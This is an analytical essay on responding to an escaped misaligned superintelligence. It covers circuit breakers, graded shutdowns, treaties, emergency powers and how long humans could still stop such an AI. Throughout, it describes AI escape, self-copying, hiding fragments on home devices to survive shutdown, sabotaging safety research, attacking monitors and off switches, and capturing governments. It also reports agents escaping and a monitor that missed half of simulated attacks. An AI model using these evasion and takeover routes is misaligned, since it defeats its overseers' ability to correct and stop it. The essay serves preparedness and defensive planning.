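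Yudkowsky asked why, if defence keeps up with attack, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced delusions before such cases appeared. He said he hadn't yet read Buterin's essay. His question rests on only one example, but it points to a real weakness in the argument, because showing that a defence is possible doesn't show that anybody will pay for it in advance.

Buterin's argument may work better for an escape than for the scenario he was criticising, in which governments trust the AI and let it run much of the economy. If people know that an AI is loose and hostile, they are less likely to ask it to design their air filters, and they may still have other AIs they can trust with the job.

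### Bargaining with an escaped AI

An AI's dependence on people might also give them something to bargain with. If the AI needs their electricity, they can offer to keep supplying it in return for limits on what the AI does.

Suppose the AI cares only about how much of the world's resources it ends up with. It thinks that if it fights, it has a 60 per cent chance of getting everything and will otherwise get nothing. It should then prefer any reliable deal that gives it more than 60 per cent. If it depends on people so much that its chance of winning is only 10 per cent, it should accept any reliable deal that gives it more than 10 per cent. So making the AI's supplies less secure improves the terms people can get, because it lowers the AI's chance of winning.

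Slow processes might also help people bargain with the AI. A single power company has little to bargain with, because if it refuses to supply the AI, the AI can go to another. People would have much more leverage if governments and companies agreed to refuse together, as they do when they impose sanctions.

Participants in Kokotajlo's discussion raised the idea but didn't work it out in much detail. Lukas Finnveden argued that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate against people and divide the gains. Another participant suggested that one of them might do better by changing sides. If three AIs shared everything equally, each would get a third, but people could offer one of them 80 per cent to help defeat the other two. Finnveden agreed that this was possible but doubted that people could credibly promise so much.

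Thane Ruthenis objected that people couldn't make a real deal with a superintelligence, because they couldn't enforce it or check that the AI meant to keep it. The AI would cooperate while it needed them and turn on them afterwards. If they asked it for tools to check its honesty, it would give them tools with hidden flaws. Even a mathematical proof might exploit a bug in the software that checked it.

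Ruthenis seems right about any deal that has to last after the AI stops needing people. Short exchanges might be easier. For example, people could offer a week of electricity if the AI gives back control of a hospital network, and the hospital's engineers could check that it has. But the AI might use that week to build its own generators. It would also have reason to distrust people, who would probably destroy it as soon as they could. So bargaining might delay a fight but probably wouldn't prevent it.

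### When people depend on the AI too

The main objection to this view is that people also depend on AI. By the time a superintelligence escapes, hospitals, banks and power companies may be unable to operate without AI. If the escaped AI shares data centres with the software that dispatches ambulances, cutting it off would hurt people immediately, while the danger of leaving it alone would still be a prediction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives this as one reason an off switch may not be enough, since people who rely on a system will press their leaders not to turn it off. An AI could encourage this dependence by being cheap and useful.

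Gruetzemacher agrees that the harm could be enormous. Losing digital infrastructure for only days could cause a supply-chain catastrophe, and a widespread power cut could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Leaders might refuse to order such a shutdown, and the threat of one would do little to deter an AI that expected them to refuse.

He proposes making shutdowns less harmful in advance by making food and medicine supplies more secure and adding spare capacity to the power system. He thinks food is the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though he says no government has acted on their work. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend creating fallback systems and maintaining the human skills needed to run things without AI.

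Food reserves and manual backups could lead governments to order a shutdown sooner, because they would reduce the harm it does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaving the AI alone would do 100 units of harm if it is as dangerous as some people fear and none if it isn't, while a shutdown would do 40 units either way. If leaders care only about expected harm, they should order the shutdown once they are more than 40 per cent sure that the AI is dangerous. If reserves and backups reduce the harm of a shutdown to 10 units, that threshold falls to 10 per cent. Leaders might reach it weeks earlier, which would shorten the time governments take to agree.

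Real leaders may not reason like this, because voters can see the deaths a blackout causes but not the catastrophe it prevented. Still, a politician is more likely to risk a shutdown that closes offices for a week than one that leaves cities without water.

This kind of preparation will probably become more expensive as people rely more on AI. A power company that still employs engineers who can run a substation by hand only needs to keep training them. If it let them go and built its procedures around AI, it would have to hire and train new people, then pay them to practise work it doesn't normally need.

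## The case for agreeing in advance on emergency action

People who hold the third view accept that legislatures and diplomats would be too slow once a misaligned AI had escaped, but think they could do a lot in the years beforehand. Governments could decide who may order a shutdown and on what evidence, install the equipment to carry it out, and persuade other countries to do the same. In the emergency, officials would only have to use powers they already had.

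Without such powers they might have to improvise. RAND runs exercises in which participants play the senior officials who advise the American president on security crises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one in which the crisis was the development of an AGI. The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. An escape would also raise a more basic question, posed in the forum post *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, of who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency.

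### Escalation and circuit breakers

Gruetzemacher divides incident management into detection, verification, response and recovery. He does not address the first two, so his plan begins when people already know that an AI is out of control.

The right response depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial. In an accidental case, thousands of AI systems might react to one another so quickly that they drain money from a market or electricity from a region before anyone can intervene. Because none of them is trying to defeat people, disconnecting them from one another should end the problem. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for such cases. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, power grids disconnect automatically when their frequency leaves its normal range, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down. These safeguards act immediately and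 are fairly easy to reset.

In an adversarial case, the AI works against the response. If engineers cut the power for an hour and then restore it, the AI comes back too. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends escalation, a planned series of increasingly severe measures. Each step is authorised by more senior officials than the last and stays in force until somebody has verified that the AI is contained. He takes the idea from nuclear strategy, where graduated threats let a country show resolve without going straight to war. His version is meant to keep the response in proportion to the danger.

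Circuit breakers are the fastest tool in the scheme, but they are mainly for problems that don't involve an adversary, and an escaped superintelligence is an adversary. Gruetzemacher thinks governments could install them now with little political difficulty, whereas an escalation plan needs the kind of authority that governments reserve for national security.

Escalating one step at a time also looks dangerous against an opponent that thinks much faster than people do, because each step warns it about the next. Gruetzemacher partly allows for this. He would consider automatic breakers with extreme thresholds if the incident had already damaged people's ability to respond, and default orders for operators in case nobody could reach them. He also describes a short period when a capable AI has just escaped but still runs on computers that people can identify. A government that had thought about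 this beforehand might decide to skip the first several steps.

### Three classes of response

Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt:

- **Class 0** affects at most one data centre. In his example, a rogue AI in a data centre spreads malware that exploits many unknown software flaws. Its operators notice and terminate it. The malware may do a lot of damage, but nobody has to shut down a network.
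- **Class 1** restricts important infrastructure, such as cloud regions, communication networks or robots. Governments might need this if, for instance, an AI had copies in forty data centres belonging to several companies.
- **Class 2** shuts down critical infrastructure on a large scale, including electricity. An example would be an AI that had taken over the networks and enough of the robots that a blackout across a continent was the only way left to stop it. Gruetzemacher would keep this for cases where humanity is about to lose power for good.

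He expects few cases to fall between Class 0 and a large Class 1 response, because an AI that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to far more than two or three.

He suggests moving up a class when the incident's damage roughly equals the damage the next class of measures would do. This makes sense for an accident, where the damage is visible. But a superintelligence that was hiding might do almost no damage until it was ready to win, and the rule would keep the response in Class 0 until then. For an escape, leaders would have to count the harm they expected as well as the harm they could see, and people would disagree much more about the expected harm.

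### Containment, neutralisation and recovery

Containment comes first because it stops the damage from growing. Gruetzemacher then wants people to neutralise the threat before lifting any of the restrictions, since otherwise they would face the same threat again.

Neutralising a hostile AI could be very hard. In one imagined scenario, an AI splits up its own files and hides the pieces on thousands of home devices, leaving behind a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds reports that governments are lifting the restrictions, it reassembles the AI, which now knows how the first attempt failed.

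Engineers could restart systems in a restricted "safe mode" while checking them. People could also use other AIs to hunt for the copies, though those AIs might need as much freedom to act as the copies have. The surest method is to leave some restrictions in place permanently or to replace the computers and network equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage had been close to existential, because the AI would probably stay quiet and people would be tempted to switch everything back on.

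Recovery can begin once the AI is contained, but it will be easier if the AI is gone. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery partly by its speed and partly by the kind of society that results. If the electricity came back but a few people had gained permanent control, or nobody could change course later, he would consider the recovery inadequate.

### Why leaders might agree to a blackout

Food reserves and manual backups lower the certainty leaders need before they order a shutdown, and they also allow the shutdown to last longer. If hospitals have generator fuel for three days and finding the AI's copies takes ten, a leader who cuts the power will have to restore it while most of the copies are still in place. A leader who foresees this may not cut it at all. With fuel for two weeks, the same order has a chance of working.

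Backups also make the threat of a shutdown more believable, and Gruetzemacher hopes this would deter an AI considering rebellion. It wouldn't deter an AI certain of winning, but one with doubts would have another reason to wait or give up.

Governments have other reasons to pay for resilience, which may matter more politically. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that damaging AI accidents may become routine, and that countries will compete on how much benefit they keep after losses from accidents. A country that lost the race to build advanced AI could still end up better off than its rivals if it coped better with the accidents. A finance minister who thinks superintelligence is science fiction could accept this argument and buy the same generators. But preparations for ordinary accidents may be too small for a misaligned superintelligence. Gruetzemacher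 warns against designing these defences with only human attackers in mind.

### A plan for governments that wake up late

Barnett and colleagues think that, unfortunately, leaders may not consider a halt until there is an emergency. Their "Last-minute Wake-up" plan is for governments that have done little to prepare when disaster strikes. It starts with an emergency shutdown, followed by worldwide monitoring of computing hardware.

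In the monitoring stage, governments would either switch advanced chips off or allow only work on them that inspectors could verify. They would put strict limits on the computing power used for training, and sometimes on running existing models. They would try to stop the most capable models from spreading. They would also ban research into more efficient algorithms, because these would let somebody build a dangerous AI with fewer chips, which are easier to hide. Barnett and colleagues hope to leave home computers alone, but that might be impossible if dangerous models had already spread or could run on ordinary hardware.

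Of their 35 measures, they give 15 a high grade for technological readiness, 12 a medium grade and 8 a low one. Some examples:

| Grade | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | No technological obstacle | Tracking chip shipments; inspecting data centres; restricting the use of chips at the data centre; limiting the open release of models |
| Medium | Needs significant work | Moving AI chips into a few registered data centres; controlling chip-making equipment; protecting models from theft |
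| Low | No working prototype, and important details still undefined | Chips that report their own location; chips that enforce limits on their own use; monitoring home computers |

A high grade doesn't mean anyone is doing the work. Governments could track chip shipments with existing technology, but the longer they wait, the more chips they will have to find, so Barnett and colleagues want international tracking to begin soon.

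Chips that limit their own use get a low grade because an AI that is good at hacking might get round a licence check, even one that stops customers who haven't paid. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should run only with a valid authorisation, and that versions of the technology already exist. But the think tank says today's systems would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

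The emergency shutdown gets much less attention. Barnett and colleagues put it in a short appendix and don't grade the measures there. They list four:

- Investigators would find the machines the AI is running on, for example from their internet addresses or by recognising text it has written.
- Besides checking customers' identities, companies would fix software flaws in advance to slow the AI's spread. Governments could also run publicity campaigns telling people not to cooperate with it.
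- As a last resort, governments could cut off parts of the electrical grid, or use electromagnetic pulses or cyber weapons, though Barnett and colleagues don't know whether this would work against an AI that had spread beyond data centres.
- Stock markets, power grids and supply chains would have circuit breakers to stop one failure from causing others.

The plans for monitoring are therefore much more developed than the plans for the emergency shutdown that is supposed to come first, even though inspectors may never get to count the chips if the shutdown fails.

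### What the other plans cover

RAND researchers have looked more closely at how an alarm would reach the people who can act on it. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that AI companies' safety frameworks don't take a consistent approach to escalating risks, and that no clear thresholds exist for triggering an emergency response. They recommend written escalation procedures with regular drills, mandatory reporting to governments, and fast, flexible containment measures. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of a lot of resources before anyone detects it. According to Gruetzemacher, another RAND paper, *The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning* by Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), concentrates on the institutions a response would need.

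*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation Apollo Research, focuses more on preventing the emergency. It reviews 130 works and sorts the scenarios found in them by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. Deviations cause some harm but are easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control means extinction. An emergency plan is most useful for the bounded cases, because deviations hardly need one and nobody would survive strict loss of control to carry one out.

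Stix and colleagues mainly advise limiting where people deploy AI systems, what resources the systems can reach and what they may do without permission. They expect competition to gradually weaken these limits until society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as it malfunctions or turns out to be misaligned. From then on, people would have to keep preventing that loss of control indefinitely. Stix and colleagues think this would require "wide-reaching, easy-to-enact emergency response plans", among other things, but they don't work out the plans.

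These proposals fit together fairly well. The Apollo limits would make an escape less likely, the RAND procedures would get the warning to a government, and the government would know from Gruetzemacher's classes what to switch off. Someone would still need the legal authority to order the shutdown.

### What governments can already do

The newest AI laws mostly give governments information. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares rules in several places. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. The European Union's code of practice allows two days for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption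 of critical infrastructure, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the law behind it.

A duty to report doesn't give anyone the power to shut anything down. The report may also come too late when an AI escapes, since a developer could argue that an AI quietly renting servers hasn't put anyone in imminent danger yet.

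China has gone further in treating AI as a possible emergency. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Its emergency law divides disaster management into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Guidelines from September 2025 apply the same four phases to generative AI, with four levels of severity, which gives officials a familiar procedure. However, Zhang and colleagues note that China's AI measures mainly address harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes.

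Governments also have general emergency laws that don't mention AI. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 defines an emergency broadly, to include events that threaten serious damage to human welfare (Nash, 2020). An AI that was shutting down hospitals would seem to qualify. One that was still hiding would be a harder case, and lawyers might argue about it for days.

In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a meeting where members of Congress and outside experts discussed "no-regrets" preparations, including for a loss of control. Some international arrangements could start without a new treaty. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, points out that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, already has crisis procedures that it could extend to shocks caused by AI. It could use them without first getting every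 state to agree, but they would cover only finance.

Companies can act on their own systems without a wider agreement. OpenAI changed its rules after its agents escaped their controls and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Axios reports. When an AI monitor flags something dangerous, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so pausing is the default when they are unsure. But the rule works only while the AI is on machines that OpenAI controls.

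### A decision with and without prior authority

In this illustrative example, a developer finds copies of its AI running on rented servers in two countries. In one version, neither country has prepared. In the other, both have already decided who can order a shutdown and on what evidence, and their engineers have practised one. The times are invented except for the first, which uses California's 24-hour limit.

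| Step | No prior authority | Prior authority |
|---|---|---|
| Developer investigates and reports | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Officials work out who is in charge and which law applies | 72 hours | 0 hours |
| Experts check the evidence | 48 hours | 12 hours |
| First government orders a shutdown | 48 hours | 2 hours |
| Second government agrees | 120 hours | 10 hours |
| Engineers shut down the servers | 24 hours | 12 hours |
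| **Total** | **336 hours (14 days)** | **60 hours (2.5 days)** |

Suppose the AI starts with 10 copies and doubles them every day. After 2.5 days it has about 57, which engineers could plausibly find. After 14 days it has more than 160,000, unless it runs out of computers first. Preparation would make the difference between a Class 0 or small Class 1 response and something close to Class 2.

The developer's report takes up 24 of the prepared governments' 60 hours. If the developer took the full 72 hours that New York allows, the total would rise to 108 hours. Governments that had done everything else would then gain most from earlier reporting. They could also let cloud companies freeze suspicious accounts as soon as a report arrived and have the experts check the evidence afterwards. Many of the copies might then stop on the second day.

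### False alarms

Freezing first and checking later would sometimes punish innocent customers. If an escape is rare, most alarms could be false even with a good detector. Suppose a real escape happens on one day in 10,000, and the alarm always catches it but also goes off by mistake on one day in 1,000. Over 10,000 days there would be about ten false alarms and one real one, so the chance that any particular alarm is real would be

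*1 ÷ (1 + 10) ≈ 9 per cent.*

That is far too low for a blackout but may be enough for something smaller. In the earlier example, a dangerous AI would do 100 units of harm and a national shutdown would do 40, so leaders needed to be more than 40 per cent sure that the AI was dangerous. If isolating one data centre would stop the AI and do only 1 unit of harm, it is worth doing at anything above 1 per cent. A government could therefore automate the measures that do little harm and can be reversed, and keep people in charge of the more harmful ones. Gruetzemacher reaches much the same conclusion, saying that circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2.

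Graded warnings would help officials tell these cases apart. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale on which level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems already in use, level 4 includes measurable harm or evidence that the AI is deliberately concealing something, and level 5 means the controls have failed. But an AI good at concealment might stay at level 2 until it was ready to defeat the controls.

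Repeated false alarms would also make people ignore warnings. Stix and colleagues worry that without a clear definition of loss of control, officials will raise false alarms over lesser incidents and the public will come to see the danger as speculative. A false alarm that closes one data centre for an hour would probably do little lasting damage to public trust, but after a mistaken national blackout, leaders might not dare to order another.

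### Abuse of emergency powers

A power that lets officials act before anyone can object is also easy to misuse. According to Counsel's *How a state of emergency became an emergency state*, England's lockdown regulations during the Covid-19 pandemic came into force as soon as the Health Secretary signed them, without a debate in Parliament. The authorities prosecuted almost 2,000 people under the regulations, including some who were protesting against them. If a government had the power to switch off networks to stop an AI, it could also use that power before an election.

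Lawmakers could have chosen closer oversight. Solicitors Journal's *Public health emergency powers and the rule of law* describes a dispute over whether the government should have used the Civil Contingencies Act, which requires stronger parliamentary oversight than the public health law it relied on. A later commission concluded that the Act wouldn't suit most public health emergencies, so people who have studied a real emergency still disagree about which law would work in one.

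Narrow powers seem safer because an official who can disconnect only registered AI data centres can't do much to suppress a protest. Legislators could also require emergency orders to expire after, say, 30 days unless they vote to renew them. This is a standard protection against governments keeping emergency powers too long, but it fits badly with Gruetzemacher's rule that restrictions should stay until someone has verified that the AI is gone. An AI that knew the expiry date could hide until it passed. Legislators might solve this by letting restrictions on people expire while keeping suspect machines disconnected until engineers had cleared them.

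### An AI that attacks the off switch

An escaped superintelligence would try to disable whatever people had built to stop it. Gruetzemacher therefore argues that circuit breakers should fail safe, disconnecting the system if somebody tampers with them. He also wants hand-operated shutdown controls on power plants, and would require two people to authorise a restart in person.

Breakers that cut the power when someone tampers with them protect people from an AI trying to keep the power on, but they also let an AI black out a city just by tampering. It could also set off repeated false alarms until tired officials removed the breakers. Backup power would limit the harm, and separate alarms that don't share software would make both attacks harder, but a system that disconnects whenever there is doubt can't avoid every mistaken disconnection.

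Attacks on the alarms may be a bigger problem than attacks on the switches, because nobody uses a switch until an alarm goes off. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring of its own AI with 40 simulated attacks, running ten trials. Half of the attacks were never caught, and only 8 were caught every time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then spent three weeks attacking the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which have since been fixed. People can already devise attacks like these, and a superintelligence would presumably find better ones.

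An AI could also study the plan before it escaped. It could learn from a public agreement who gives the order, which data centres engineers would disconnect first and how long they usually take. Governments could keep some details secret, but the engineers need to know them, and the regular drills that Somani and colleagues want would leave records that an AI could steal. The safest parts of the plan to publish are those that work even if the AI knows them, such as a switch that only a person in the building can turn.

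## How long humans could still contest an escaped AI

A shutdown switch that only a person in the building can turn is useful only while turning it would still stop the AI, and nobody knows how long that would be. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* reports that there is no widely accepted estimate of how soon an AI catastrophe might happen. It also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that current systems show early signs of some relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. Any estimate of how long humans could still stop an escaped AI is therefore about systems that don't exist yet.

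### Five stages after an escape

How long people could still stop an escaped AI may depend on what it would have to gain before they no longer could.

| Stage | What the AI gains | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First outside copies | A few copies on rented or hacked machines | Shut down those machines, close the accounts, fix the flaws it used |
| 2. Secure computing power | Enough machines in enough places to survive losing some | Freeze payments, restrict chips, inspect data centres, cut off whole cloud regions |
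| 3. Growth in capability | Better methods, or a more capable successor | All of the above, but faster, and with help from other AIs that people trust |
| 4. Influence | Helpers, dependent companies, friendly officials | Sanctions, bargaining, and action by institutions that the AI hasn't won over |
| 5. Independent physical power | Weapons, robots, factories and electricity of its own | Blackouts and military attack, until it no longer needs anything people can destroy |

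An escaped AI would probably be weakest at the start. Its developer's data centre may have held hundreds of thousands of chips, but after escaping, the AI would have only the computing power it could rent or hack. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, a misaligned AI called Agent-4 treats copying itself out as a last resort because it would then have little computing power, no powerful allies and no excuse if caught.

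A bill in the United States Congress from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran might help at this stage. According to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*, it would require developers to keep the ability to turn off their advanced models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A shutdown would work on copies still running on the developer's machines, but not on copies on somebody else's server.

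The second stage begins when losing a few machines no longer matters to the AI. Suppose investigators have an 80 per cent chance of finding each site where it runs, and that each search succeeds or fails independently. Their chance of finding every site is 33 per cent if there are 5 sites, but about 1 in 7,500 if there are 40. Even if the investigators are as skilled as before, they now need a broader measure, such as shutting down every data centre that can't account for its customers.

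In the third stage, the AI gets more out of each machine, so each machine that people fail to find is more useful to it. In the fourth stage, it starts to influence the people who would have to respond. The fifth stage depends on robots and chip factories, and the AI could lose a war before it has them.

The point of no return could fall in any of the last three stages. An AI might become too capable for anyone to find, or persuade enough governments to protect it, or build an industry that runs without people. While it still needed power stations that people operate, it might also acquire a weapon that could kill most of humanity. Using it would be close to suicide, but threatening to use it might make people back down.

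The stages can also come in a different order. In *AI 2027* (2025), the scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and others that Buterin criticised, Agent-4 never breaks out of its developer's data centre. It has no reason to, because the company trusts it with more and more work and lets it design its own successor. Such an AI begins at the fourth stage with some of the best computing power in the world, and laws that let officials seize rented servers wouldn't affect it.

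### What the scenarios assume

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 starts working against its developer, the fictional company OpenBrain, in September 2027. Researchers become suspicious when they find that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some safety research, as though it had been sabotaging the work. In October somebody leaks their memo to the press. A committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. According to the summary, the AI later captures the government so thoroughly that the government is very unlikely to shut it down. The AI kills everyone in mid-2030, once it has enough robots.

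The 2026 scenario changes the story by letting Agent-4 resist shutdown and giving OpenBrain two strong competitors. In early October 2027, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Late that month, it copies itself to cryptocurrency farms and small cloud companies around the world. On 5 November, it publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough chips can run it.

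The American government responds within weeks. It threatens sanctions against any country that runs Agent-4, and offers 15 per cent of America's AI computing power to governments that accept inspections of their large data centres. By the end of December the main powers have signed a treaty, which begins by shutting down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

The length of the contest is harder to work out in two other stories. The two years in the title of AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* include the time before the AI acts against anyone. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, nobody suspects the AI, so the important period is the time it can stay hidden.

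| Scenario | Escape or defection | Point of no return | Interval | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | September 2027, without leaving the data centre | After the October vote and before the killing in mid-2030 | Between 1 and 33 months | People keep trusting the AI because they fear losing to China |
| AI Futures Project | Late October 2027 | Arguably the end of 2028 | About 14 months | A rival AI has more computing power, so the escaped AI prefers a deal |
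| Clymer | Partway through the two years | Before the end of the two years | Less than two years | AI takes over AI research and speeds it up |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A secret escape | While nobody suspects an AI | As long as it stays hidden | People misread what they see |

The points of no return in the table are inferences from the plots, and readers could reasonably place them elsewhere. In *AI 2027*, the October vote looks like the last good chance to stop Agent-4, though a braver government might have managed it in 2028. The vote would have gone the other way if two of the six members who voted to continue had changed their minds. In the scenario's other ending, which starts from a decision to slow down, people keep control of their AI.

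In the AI Futures Project scenario, the three leading AIs have already secretly agreed to divide up space when people sign the treaty and seem to have won. The AIs design a new AI to enforce both the treaty and their own bargain, and by the end of 2028 it runs on most of the world's AI chips. People keep the Earth and a quarter of everything else, but by then they probably can't change the terms.

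In this story, sanctions, inspections and a treaty all take effect within about ten weeks of the escape. If that pace were realistic, it would support the view that slow processes would keep some leverage. Kokotajlo finds it "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", although he says similar things happen quite often in the exercises his group runs.

These dates reflect what the authors find plausible, not measurements, and they depend on choices the authors made for other reasons. The AI Futures Project kept the calendar of *AI 2027* to change only a few things at a time. It says that when *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was its single most likely year for superhuman AI, not its median forecast. It also thinks the plot depends more on how fast AI improves than on the year this happens.

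The agreement between the first two rows isn't independent evidence either, because the same group produced both and assumed fast progress in both. *AI 2027* compares guessing a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The group chose a concrete story over a vague claim that the AI would find a way to win, but said they weren't particularly attached to it. The story's main value here is probably that it's easier to criticise, since a reader who doubts the 14 months can say which event would take longer.

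### Amodei's warning

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay about the swarm of OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face in July. He worried that within 6–12 months a similar swarm might be able to seize the whole internet and hold on to it with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under the hijacker's control), as Franzen reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (2026). His forecast is about when a swarm might gain this ability, not how long humans could contest an AI that had already escaped.

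Amodei's 6–12 months run from the essay to when the capability might exist, which would be between March and September 2027. He didn't say how long a takeover would take once a swarm had started one, so his forecast is consistent with a takeover lasting a weekend or a year.

He also attached conditions. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes him describing a swarm with greater abilities than the July swarm but a similar level of misalignment. The Straits Times adds that he was assuming capabilities would keep accelerating without enough guardrails.

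Humans could also still contest an AI that had taken over the internet. Amodei thought such a takeover might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, a disaster the world economy could survive. An AI with a huge botnet would have reached the second stage and perhaps part of the fourth, but people would still own the power stations.

Several security experts doubt that an escaped AI could take over the whole internet. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said this would be nearly impossible, and expensive, because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said that an ordinary botnet costs its owner very little, while a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power. He called this dependence "a clear leash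 we've never had on a botnet". A company can cut off agents that use its model, and agents that use a freely available model still need chips, which cost money.

An escaped AI would be harder to restrain. It would have its own weights, so no company could cut off its access to the model, and it could steal computing power instead of paying for it. But hijacked devices like doorbells and office printers can't run a large AI model. The AI would still need powerful chips, and most of those are in data centres whose owners watch their electricity bills and might notice the extra use.

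Other experts thought Amodei was closer to the truth. Rahul Madduluri, who co-founded the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars in damage, because they would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers. His argument is a good reason to expect a lot of damage in a short time, but a weaker reason to expect that people couldn't recover.

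### From 100 chips to 10,000

Suppose an escaped AI starts with 100 advanced chips and wants 10,000. It needs

*log₂(10,000 ÷ 100) ≈ 6.6 doublings.*

If each doubling takes two weeks, it gets there in about 13 weeks. If each takes two months, it needs about 13 months.

Preparation would also make a very large difference against an AI that doubles its chips every two weeks, but a fairly small one against an AI that doubles them every two months. In the earlier example, governments that had agreed on a plan in advance finished their response in 20 days, and governments that hadn't took 75. The faster AI has about 270 chips after 20 days and about 4,100 after 75. The slower one has about 125 and 235.

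Neither rate could last. *AI 2027* describes a Chinese development zone with "millions" of chips, about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If that means two million, the world has about 20 million. An AI that doubled its chips every two weeks would have all of them after 35 weeks, and people would notice long before then that they had lost the use of their own chips.

Even with a correct count of the AI's chips, we couldn't determine the point of no return. Ten thousand chips in one building are easy to switch off once found, but a thousand in a country whose government protects the AI could be much harder to reach. The AI might also learn to do the work of ten thousand chips with a thousand.

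Training a large model also requires thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly, whereas separate copies of a finished model can run almost anywhere. Under the treaty in the AI Futures Project scenario, inspectors therefore cut the high-speed cables between the chips that stay on, which stops anyone from training a new AI on them but lets existing AIs keep working. Similarly, an escaped AI with 10,000 chips spread over hundreds of small sites could run many copies of itself but would struggle to train a successor.

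How long humans could contest an escaped AI also depends on how much computing power everyone else has. Fortune (2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei predicted that by about 2027 there would be computing clusters large enough to run millions of AIs at superhuman speed. He compared these AIs to a country of geniuses, which would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. An escaped AI with 10,000 chips could run far fewer copies of itself, and the AIs on the larger clusters might be working against it.

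### Self-improvement on stolen or rented hardware

The chip count would matter much less if the AI could quickly make itself far more intelligent. *AI 2027* gives unusually specific numbers for this kind of self-improvement, and they come from people who expect fast progress.

By September 2027 in that scenario, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human, so each does about a year of thinking every week. Yet together they speed up the discovery of better algorithms only about 50 times, because they are always waiting for computing power to run their experiments. Total progress speeds up by less, since about half of it used to come from adding chips, and the AI can't make chips arrive any sooner. Earlier that year, when research on algorithms runs 10 times faster than normal, overall progress runs only about 5 times faster.

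OpenBrain has about 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power, or four million chips if the world has 20 million. It uses 6 per cent of its share to run 250,000 copies of an earlier model, about one chip per copy, and 25 per cent, about a million chips, for experiments.

Suppose an escaped AI has 10,000 chips and uses half of them to run about 5,000 copies of itself and the other half for experiments. It would have 1/200 of OpenBrain's experimental capacity, so experiments that OpenBrain could finish in a week would take the AI 200 weeks, or nearly four years.

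This probably overstates the delay. The AI would choose experiments that need little computing power, and it would take with it everything it had learned inside the company. It might already have planned its successor. Some improvements need only careful thought, and 5,000 copies thinking at 50 times human speed can do a lot of that. Still, in *AI 2027*, the leading Chinese company moves at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has half the computing power. If pace stayed proportional to computing power down to 10,000 chips, escaping would be a very bad choice for an AI that wanted to improve itself quickly.

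Work in AI laboratories in 2026 gives some support to both sides. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company's staff first used chatbots to generate short snippets of code, which they copied across by hand. Later agents could write and edit code on their own, sometimes whole files at a time. Writing code is only part of research, since somebody still has to decide what is worth building. But AI is clearly taking over some of the work that an escaped AI would have to do for itself.

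Those agents have large data centres and human colleagues who choose the projects and catch mistakes, and an escaped AI would lose both. Anthropic warns that an AI able to build its own successor without people might increase the risk of losing control, but it doesn't claim to have such an AI.

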